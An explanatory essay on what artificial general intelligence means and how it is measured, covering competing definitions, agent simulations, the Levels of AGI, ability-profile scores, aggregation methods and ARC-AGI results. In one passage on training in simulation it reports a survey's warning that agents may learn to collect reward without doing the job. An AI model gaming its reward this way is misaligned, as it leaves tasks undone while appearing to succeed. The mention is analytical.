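# Artificial general intelligence as a goal: what would count as human-level behaviour, and what agent simulations show about it

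## What artificial general intelligence means, and how simulations enter the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a human across a wide range of cognitive tasks. OpenAI has made it the company's mission, and researchers at Google DeepMind have published frameworks for recognising it, but there is still no agreed test. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine well-known definitions and found that they differ on which tasks count, which people to compare the machine with, and whether it needs a body. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) still saw no clear framework for measuring progress, and proposed one.

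Some of the evidence people cite on this question comes from agent simulations. An agent simulation is a software environment in which one or more agents act while people watch, study, train or test them. The environment can be anything from a village described in text to a photorealistic house. An agent is an AI system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues a goal over many steps. Many current agents are built around a language model, which is an AI model that learns to predict text and that developers usually train further to follow instructions and act.

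### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. His examples included running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could do such jobs in place of people. Gubrud also doubted that they would stop at the human level, because a machine that reasoned as well as a person would also be tireless, have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and be reproducible without twenty years of education. Burnell and colleagues omit the words "industrial or military" when they quote his definition,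 which obscures how closely he tied the idea to industry and the military.

The phrase did not spread from there. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought the provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Neither man knew of Gubrud's paper. The dates are a little uncertain. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the coinage to 2001 and the book's publication to 2007, while Goertzel remembers the book coming out in 2005.

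The inventor Ray Kurzweil was using an obvious alternative, "strong AI", for much the same thing. Goertzel disliked that term partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to the people who had built the chess champion Deep Blue. "Strong AI" also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis that a computer with the right program really has a mind. "General intelligence" also appealed because it recalled the *g* factor, which IQ tests are supposed to measure.

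The book's definition required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", an ability to solve complex problems in varied contexts, and an ability to learn to solve problems the system had no information about when it was built. Goertzel and Pennachin were thus concerned with whether a machine could cope with a problem it had not been prepared for, while Gubrud was concerned with whether it could take over a job. Most later definitions lean towards one of these criteria.

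### How AGI became a corporate goal

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI stated its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this definition into breadth (the system has to manage many kinds of work) and autonomy (it has to do so without a person directing every action). Because the definition says "outperform", a system that only equalled human workers would not qualify.

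Morris and colleagues like that the definition offers a possible yardstick, economic value, and ignores how the system works inside. But they object that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price. They also object that economic value appears only after somebody puts a system to work, so a machine that could do the job might never qualify if the law kept it out of the workplace. They would rather judge a system by what it could do.

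Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which dates from 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave both companies a reason to operationalise the term, which means replacing a vague concept with a stated procedure that yields a measurement. Willison (2026) follows the attempts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that an agreement from the previous year had defined AGI as systems able to generate all the profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that made its revenue-share payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".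 Willison takes this to be the end of the clause. An accountant could check a profit threshold, but one very lucrative narrow product might pass it, so passing would not show that a system is general.

OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats the mission without defining AGI and also discusses superintelligence. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", a remark quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman also told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

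### Breadth, level and consciousness

Much of the confusion comes from treating generality, the breadth of tasks a system can handle, as the same thing as how well it does each task. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Generality is also a matter of degree, since Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, only more general than another.

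Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes this separation to mean that AGI has already arrived. He tells Musser that if the G stands for generality, language models qualify, because a system that has mastered language will take on an open-ended range of requests. Morris and colleagues respond to an earlier version of this argument, which he wrote with Peter Norvig in 2023. They accept that the models are broad but deny that breadth is enough. In their view, a model that can write code or do mathematics, but is not reliably correct, is not yet good enough at those tasks for them to count. The disagreement is about what qualifies as AGI, and both sides could agree about everything a particular model did.

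Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. Early AGI researchers expected machines to reach the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", and keep improving. But Agüera y Arcas finds that people who say "AGI" now often mean superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious.

Neither scale measures consciousness. Researchers have no agreed method for establishing whether a machine is conscious, so they could not test for AGI if its definition required consciousness. Morris and colleagues therefore define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of its internal workings, as do Burnell and colleagues. By these definitions, a system could be an AGI without being conscious.

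### Four meanings of human-level behaviour

"Human-level" is still ambiguous. People who credit a machine with complex human-level behaviour may mean that it seems human, that it does what real people do, that it gets tasks done as well as people, or that it learns as fast as people. These meanings differ even for an ordinary chore such as planning a birthday party.

Believability is how human a behaviour seems to the people watching it. A system could plan the party by chatting with friends, fretting about the weather and changing its mind about the cake, and anyone who read the messages would take it for a harried host, even if it had forgotten to book a room. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 tests for believability by having a judge try to tell from text alone whether a person or a machine is answering. Morris and colleagues object that in practice it mostly shows how easy people are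 to fool. The term "believability" comes from the design of interactive characters. *Perceived AGI* (2026) applies it to language models and argues that a capable system can also lack it, since a system can win every benchmark and still "feel like a vending machine".

Fidelity is how closely simulated behaviour matches what real people did or said. Suppose the host is a real woman, Anna, and the system has to predict how she will plan the party. Anna invites too many people, leaves the shopping to the last afternoon and forgets that her brother cannot eat nuts. A faithful simulation of Anna makes the same mistakes, so its fidelity is high even though the party is bad. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) treats fidelity to a population as the extent to which a model reproduces the whole distribution of that population's responses, so a hundred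 simulated hosts should include about as many careless ones as a hundred real hosts.

Researchers sometimes conflate fidelity with believability. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on validating simulated research subjects, describes studies in which human raters try to tell machine-written text from human text. When the raters fail, this is evidence that the text seems human, but some researchers offer it as evidence that the simulation is valid. A stranger could find the simulated Anna convincing even if she did nothing that Anna would do, and only a comparison with Anna herself would expose the error.

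Competence is how well a system completes tasks, compared with people given the same tasks. A competent party planner stays within the budget, asks about allergies and finds a new caterer when the old one cancels. It might do all of this in four seconds by sending forty identical form letters, and it would still be competent even though no guest would mistake it for a person. Gubrud's definition and OpenAI's Charter are both about competence.

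Learning efficiency is how little experience a system needs to master an unfamiliar task. Suppose the competent planner learned from records of a million parties and must now plan a wedding whose customs appear in none of them. Someone who had been a guest at two such weddings could probably help run a third, while the planner might need thousands more examples. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, doubts current models for this reason. He tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn much better. Quick learning does not guarantee competence, though, since a bright twelve-year-old who picks up party planning fast will still give a poor first party.

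### Simulation as display, training ground and test

*SIMA 2* (2025), a paper on a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games, traces the use of games in AI research back to work on board games by Claude Shannon, Turing and Arthur Samuel in the 1950s. The proposal to use simulated worlds as a route to human-level AI goes back to John Laird and Michael van Lent of the University of Michigan. In the 2000 conference version of their paper, they observed that building systems with all the capabilities of humans was one of AI's fundamental goals, but that few researchers were directly pursuing it. Goertzel, who was looking for a book title at about the same time, also remembers the goal being neglected.

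In *Human-Level AI's Killer Application*, Laird and van Lent (2001) made the measured claim that interactive computer games are a rich environment for "incremental research on human-level AI". They noted that game worlds and characters were becoming steadily more complex and realistic. For each genre, they described the roles that a human-level AI could play and the research problems that each role would raise. A character in an adventure game, for example, may have to find its way about, plan, and deal with other characters, all in the same world and within the time the player will wait, whereas a chess program only has to choose moves.

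People have since called simulations steps toward AGI on three separate grounds, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One way simulations enter the argument is as displays of agents behaving like people. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* distinguishes agents that pursue goals and act for a user, by reserving flights or ordering groceries, from agents that simulate human behaviour and attitudes. Displays use the second kind, and the best known is Smallville, a small virtual town whose residents run on a language model. A display can establish believability, and it can establish fidelity if somebody also collects data from real people. It is much weaker evidence of competence, because a simulated town leaves out practical problems, such as a caterer failing to turn up, so a party goes well if the characters agree that it did.

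Simulations also enter the argument as places to train agents. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, lists the advantages: interaction costs less than in the real world, researchers can run far more of it and repeat it exactly, and agents can make mistakes that would be unacceptable elsewhere. It also warns that designers may specify the reward badly, so that the agent learns to collect reward without doing the job, and that skills learned in a controlled environment often transfer poorly to a working system. Training environments have grown from Atari games to three-dimensional and multiplayer worlds. The newest are generated by world models, which predict how an environment changes in response to actions. Google DeepMind presents its world model Genie 3, like SIMA 2, as a step toward AGI. *TongSIM* (2025) describes a platform with similar ambitions, on which software can lay out thousands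 of different indoor scenes so that agents do not just adapt to one floor plan. The argument for training in simulation depends on whether practice there produces abilities that hold up outside it, and realistic scenes cannot establish that it does.

The remaining reason to use simulations is to test for general intelligence. *AI GameStore* (2026) argues that people design games to prepare themselves for the challenges of a changing world. The set of all conceivable human games would therefore amount to a curriculum for human life, and a system that excelled across the set would show human-like general intelligence. The premise is open to question, because people also make games to pass the time or to make money, and most games have fixed rules and a clear way to win, which much of life lacks. *AI GameStore* also lists practical obstacles: copyright, incompatible platforms, the privacy of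 human players' data, and models too slow for games that run in real time.

It also lists the fact that developers do not disclose what their models trained on. An agent that has practised in an environment may score well there by remembering it, so a fair test of whether a skill generalises needs held-out environments, which the developer has kept out of training. A laboratory can arrange that for its own agent, but outsiders testing a commercial model with undisclosed training data have to build new environments and keep them private until the test.

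## Scoring a system against human abilities

Before a score on even a perfectly fair test can be called human-level, someone has to decide which abilities count, which people to compare the system with, and how far a strong result in one area can make up for a weak one elsewhere. Three groups of researchers proposed detailed answers, in 2023, 2025 and 2026. All three schemes mainly measure competence, though each also includes the ability to learn among the abilities it requires.

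### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues compared nine definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. It should require both breadth and performance. It should leave out physical tasks but include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. It should depend on whether a system could do a job, whether or not anyone employs it. Test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even where that makes them harder to grade automatically. Finally, the definition should set out stages of progress, like the standard levels of driving automation.

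The scheme built on these principles sorts systems into two columns. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Within each column, the scheme ranks systems by how they compare with people.

| Level | Human comparison | Narrow examples | General examples, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
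| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

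The percentiles refer to people who have the skill. A system that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in English, so reaching the 50th percentile is harder than outperforming half of all people. To get a general rating, a system has to meet the standard on most cognitive tasks. The language models of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI overall. They thought Competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by "AGI", and that the definition in OpenAI's Charter fitted Exceptional AGI better.

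The scheme does not list the tasks a system must be tested on or fix the share it must pass. Morris and colleagues guessed that this share would be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Testers could fairly easily deny a system a level by finding some tasks that people can typically do and it cannot, but to grant a level they would have to trust that any undiscovered failures are too obscure to matter. Until such a benchmark exists, the placements in the table are educated judgements.

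Two columns are also a coarse way to describe breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give generality five levels above zero. An agent at G.1 has mastered a single task, such as one game. At G.2 it has mastered a family of similar tasks, such as board games. At G.3 it works across domains that call for different abilities, at G.4 it covers the majority of human cognitive domains, and at G.5 it covers all of them. They place AlphaGo at G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. This scale adds levels between narrow and general, but it defines them with phrases like "operate successfully" rather than percentiles, so anyone using it needs a standard of performance from another source.

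### Ten abilities from the study of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It takes its list of tasks from psychology, dividing cognition according to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory by giving many people many different tests and looking at which scores tended to rise and fall together. It has general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below that, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory.

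Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each one 10 points out of 100. A system that scored 100 would be an AGI.

| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
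| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar puzzles, planning, inferring what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new names, stories and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
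| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, comparing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation (working out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong"). GPT-5 lost half the induction points and the adaptation point, which left it with 7 of the 10. Evaluators assign the points by hand, using whatever tests seem best at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to raise the score by training on one dataset, but two careful evaluators could reach different totals.

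The total score rose by 30 points from the GPT-4 of 2023 to GPT-5. Twelve of those points came from processing images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do in these tests, and thirteen came from mathematics and reasoning. The score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero because neither model kept learning after its training ended, so a user who told GPT-5 a name one day could not rely on it to recall the name the next day.

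Developers can work around a model's memory limits by putting a whole project's documents into its working memory at the start of each session, or by letting it search the web for facts it cannot reliably recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they give a false impression of generality. This view is in tension with the principle that only results matter, under which a workaround that does the job is as good as a memory. But their objection is partly about results, because long inputs are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and become impractical when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

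It is hard to say how a current model would score, because as of August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' project website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's 57% is the score of a model released in August 2025. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) reviewed the missing points and expected ordinary engineering to recover most of them, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When he later reshared the essay, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in that forecast, but he gave no new scores.

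### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues, a group that includes Morris and Legg, thought that existing tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, missed parts of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. Their list has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these building blocks. They left speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and would measure it separately.

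Their procedure begins with a large set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty and stay private, and an independent third party should check them. The researchers then recruit a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They chose this group to capture a wide range of human ability while including skills that people mostly develop through schooling. The participants get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the AI system. Finally, the researchers calculate the percentage of participants the system beats on each faculty, with the uncertainty, and report all ten results as a profile.

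According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on one of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They would still want further scrutiny of the second system before drawing conclusions. A system that beats the median on all ten falls between these two, but it clears a much higher bar than an average person does, because few people are above average at everything. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, only about one person in eleven would beat the median on all ten.

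This is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems. Learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition had the fewest good tests. In March 2026 Google DeepMind announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for designing tests of those five abilities.

Evaluators also have to decide what they are testing. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during a test. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the model and its built-in tools together, since that is how people use it. They admit that this is a little like concluding that somebody has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. Giving human participants the same tools makes the comparison fair, but a test of historical knowledge that allows web searches still does not measure memory.

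### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total could mislead. A system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would be an amnesiac, and its impressive total would conceal the fact. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way to add up the scores, using the generalised mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

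Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the domain scores, and $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At $p = 1$, the formula is the arithmetic mean, so a point counts the same in every domain. As $p$ falls, low scores reduce the result more. At $p = 0$, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. At $p = -1$, it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more.

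Suppose one system scores 60 in all ten domains, and another scores 100 in six and 0 in the other four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 60. The geometric mean is also 60 for the first system, but it is 0 for the second because a single zero makes the product zero. Fourati's overall measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which is 60 for the first system and about 16 for the second.

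Fourati starts from an earlier figure of 58% for GPT-5 and calculates a geometric mean of 16, a harmonic mean of 0 and an overall measure of 24, compared with 7 for GPT-4. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which would normally make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. A floor a thousand times higher would give a geometric mean of about 31, and one a thousand times lower would give about 8. The overall measure also depends partly on this arbitrary choice.

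The measure does capture a real difference, though. Fourati simulates a future model that is identical to GPT-5 except for a memory storage score of 30. Its arithmetic mean rises from 58 to 61, while its geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. If memory is what holds these systems back, the larger increase better describes what a user would gain.

But not every ability is a bottleneck. GPT-5 earned 6 of the 10 points for hearing, with full marks for speech recognition and zeros for phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement, which are worth a point each. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within the domain, the score falls almost to zero, and he concludes that the original score was inflated. The method could equally be too harsh, because dividing a domain more finely produces more zeros, and a zero for rhythm alone can remove nearly all of a system's score. A deaf adult might also score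 close to zero in auditory processing, and nobody would conclude that the person lacked general intelligence. A strict mean makes sense for abilities that many others depend on, but somebody has to show which abilities those are.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% is to the 10% to 18% it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, since the percentages are on unrelated scales and harder or easier puzzles would have changed the ARC-AGI-2 results. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both recommend reporting the full list of domain scores, which is more useful than any average for most purposes.

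### Which people, and which tasks

All of these schemes compare machines with people, but Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that there is no single human standard to compare them with. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has fixed the tasks or resources for comparing them.

The schemes deal with this objection by naming a comparison group, but each names a different one. A system that translates Portuguese rather badly might fall below the 50th percentile of people who can translate Portuguese, the group Morris and colleagues would use. The same system might beat 95% of the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues want, because in most countries few people know any Portuguese. Hendrycks and colleagues would ask whether a well-educated adult should be able to translate Portuguese at all. Each comparison is clear once stated, so the objection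 does not rule out measurement, but a system that is human-level on one scheme may not be human-level on another.

Majumdar defines a system's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from some distribution, within a fixed budget of time, computing power and other resources. This score always depends on the choice of tasks, so "AGI" is undefined until somebody says which tasks they mean.

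The choice of weights does affect the score, but how much that matters depends on the claim. If Hendrycks and colleagues left out speed, as Burnell and colleagues do, GPT-5 would have 54 points out of 90, or 60%. If they counted memory storage twice, it would have 57 out of 110, or 52%. Both scores are far below 100%, so the finding that GPT-5 fell well short does not depend on the exact weights. A claim that some system had narrowly passed the threshold would depend on them much more.

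Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. How much this matters depends on what counts as small. If performance is scored from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can move the average by at most 0.01, which matters only for a system already close to the threshold. A slight change to every task, such as rewording, is more worrying if the system then fails at most of them. Testers can check for this by rephrasing questions, which Hendrycks and colleagues already recommend as a defence against developers who train on the test.

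A further theorem shows that no computer program can certify AGI correctly in every case. A similar theorem shows that no program can always tell whether another program will ever crash, yet engineers still test software. Testing an AI system can likewise provide good evidence, though not proof.

### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

An IQ test is useful because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, so their scores help predict abilities that the test didn't measure. A machine might do well on the same test without having those other abilities. Morris and colleagues warned about this in 2023 and said that researchers should check whether psychological tests are valid for machines before using them.

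A system's score on a human test can be misleading. Psychologists use Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete visual patterns, to measure reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that the leading models of 2025 did worse than most people when they saw the patterns as images, but gained 15 to 40 points and beat most people when they got a description in words. For those models, the image version largely tested how well they could interpret pictures, so an evaluator who took the score at face value would have wrongly blamed their reasoning.

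Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked at whether models have anything like the general factor that psychologists find in people. Scores on eight benchmarks were positively correlated in all 28 pairings. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 60% in typical human studies. On the face of it, ability is more uniform across tests in models than in people.

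But AI models, unlike the people in a human study, are successive versions of one another. Developers design each model to beat the last one, train it on much the same text, and know which benchmarks it will face, so scores on different benchmarks rise together over time. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary go up together among schoolchildren because both increase with age. When Krakauer separated the models by period, using four benchmarks, the single factor accounted for 92% of the variation in the year to March 2024 and only 64% from September 2024, after developers began to release specialised reasoning models. The drop fits with models becoming more specialised, but the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm it.

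In an earlier study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac also found a strong common factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They thought it looked more like accumulated knowledge than the ability to handle new problems, and suggested calling it "artificial general achievement".

One reply is to expect less of the tests. If a score only records that a system can do certain things, and the evaluator has used several formats to make sure, it does not matter whether the system relies on the same underlying ability as a person. Hendrycks and colleagues partly take this approach by treating most individual datasets as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a system can do a task. A score read this way no longer supports conclusions about untested tasks, which are much of what people want from a measure of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still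 have to show how each faculty they describe relates to performance in real work.

### Whether the word can be settled at all

The remaining objection is that people will always argue about what AGI means. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described certain terms in politics, art and morality as essentially contested. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about how to apply these terms, because applying one to something praises it as well as describing it. "Intelligence" seems to have several of the features Gallie listed, although Aguilera Briones leaves open whether it has all of them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly traces the lack of agreement about AGI to conflicting values, which further technical work would not resolve. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025)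 goes further and proposes dropping AGI as a goal.

Aguilera Briones argues that better data would not make three measurement programmes converge, because they measure different quantities. Morris and colleagues measure performance and breadth, Hendrycks and colleagues measure a profile of abilities, and the researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills.

He responds by asking which definitions suit a given use, rather than looking for a single true one. He scores them on five criteria, then asks who wrote each one, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. He tests this approach on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that the claim holds only if AGI is defined by task performance. It fails under the levels, ability-profile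 and skill-learning approaches, and cannot be judged under an economic definition without data on how much labour the systems have replaced. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, so other people might well get different results.

The argument is persuasive about the word "AGI" but less so about the measurements. People who disagree about what counts as AGI can still agree that GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. But when a contract or a law depends on the name, it matters what is called AGI and who does the scoring. Two of the three schemes here come from Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of system they would rate. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to check the tasks and the results.

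## Tests of what a system can do

Most of the points and percentiles in those schemes reward skills that a system already has. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because a system with enough built-in knowledge or training data can reach almost any score on a chosen task and still fail at the next one. In his example, a person who plays chess well must have learned the game, using an ability that would also have helped them learn many other things. A chess program's skill is not evidence of such an ability, because the programmers may have done all the general thinking themselves.

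Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over some range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from the practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise equally, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet thinks it makes no sense to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense, since even people are specialists. They are good at packing flat shapes, worse with solid ones and very bad at it in four dimensions. He would test machines over the range of tasks that people can do. He claims that people can build tests on his definition, but not that it is the one true definition.

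Such a test needs tasks that nobody has practised and that require only knowledge everybody shares. Chollet based this shared knowledge on developmental psychology, which suggests that people are born with a basic grasp of lasting objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. His first test, ARC-AGI-1, assumes only this knowledge. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, and about five minutes per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025.

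Language models that reason at length began to solve ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, but models that answer without reasoning first still did badly on it in early 2026. By November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

It is less clear how efficiently the models learned. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, suspects that leading models had been trained on material like that in the first two tests, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt gave the colours only as numbers and never mentioned ARC, but the model's reasoning correctly matched the numbers to the colours ARC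 uses.

### Unfamiliar games

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The player gets a simple video game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells instead of a fixed puzzle. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. The opening level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private, and the 25 public ones are deliberately easier.

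The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system finishes it in $a$, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 gets full marks, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. Official runs stop at about that point because testing is expensive. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth one fifteenth of the marks and the last a third. A system can earn a small bonus by beating the baseline on a level, but its score for a game cannot exceed 100%.

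The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A system that finished only the tutorial level of each five-level game, taking twice as many actions as people, would have scored about 1.7%. The models therefore made very little progress through the games, and slow play alone doesn't explain their scores.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves, so a system can think for as long as it likes between them. The score measures only how much experience the system needs during the game, whereas Chollet's definition of intelligence would account for the enormous amount of text a language model has already learned from. People also start with a lifetime of experience, though they have read far less.

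The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people can finish each game, though a typical person would not finish them all. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is the median result among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described a stricter baseline at launch, the second-best of the ten players. A score of 100% now means roughly that a system does as well on every level as a typical player who completed it.

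### One model, two scores

By September 2026 a model had come close to full marks, though only in one of the two harnesses that ARC Prize used.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (launch) | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

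The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The figures for the two GPT-6.2 models are also the foundation's, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In the standard harness, a model loses its private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it wrote. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's software to preserve that reasoning and condense the conversation when it gets long.

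Memory mattered much more than reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize ran at six effort levels. The model scored 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest level, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at the highest. The standard score therefore seems to reflect how well the model keeps notes at least as much as how well it can work out an unfamiliar game.

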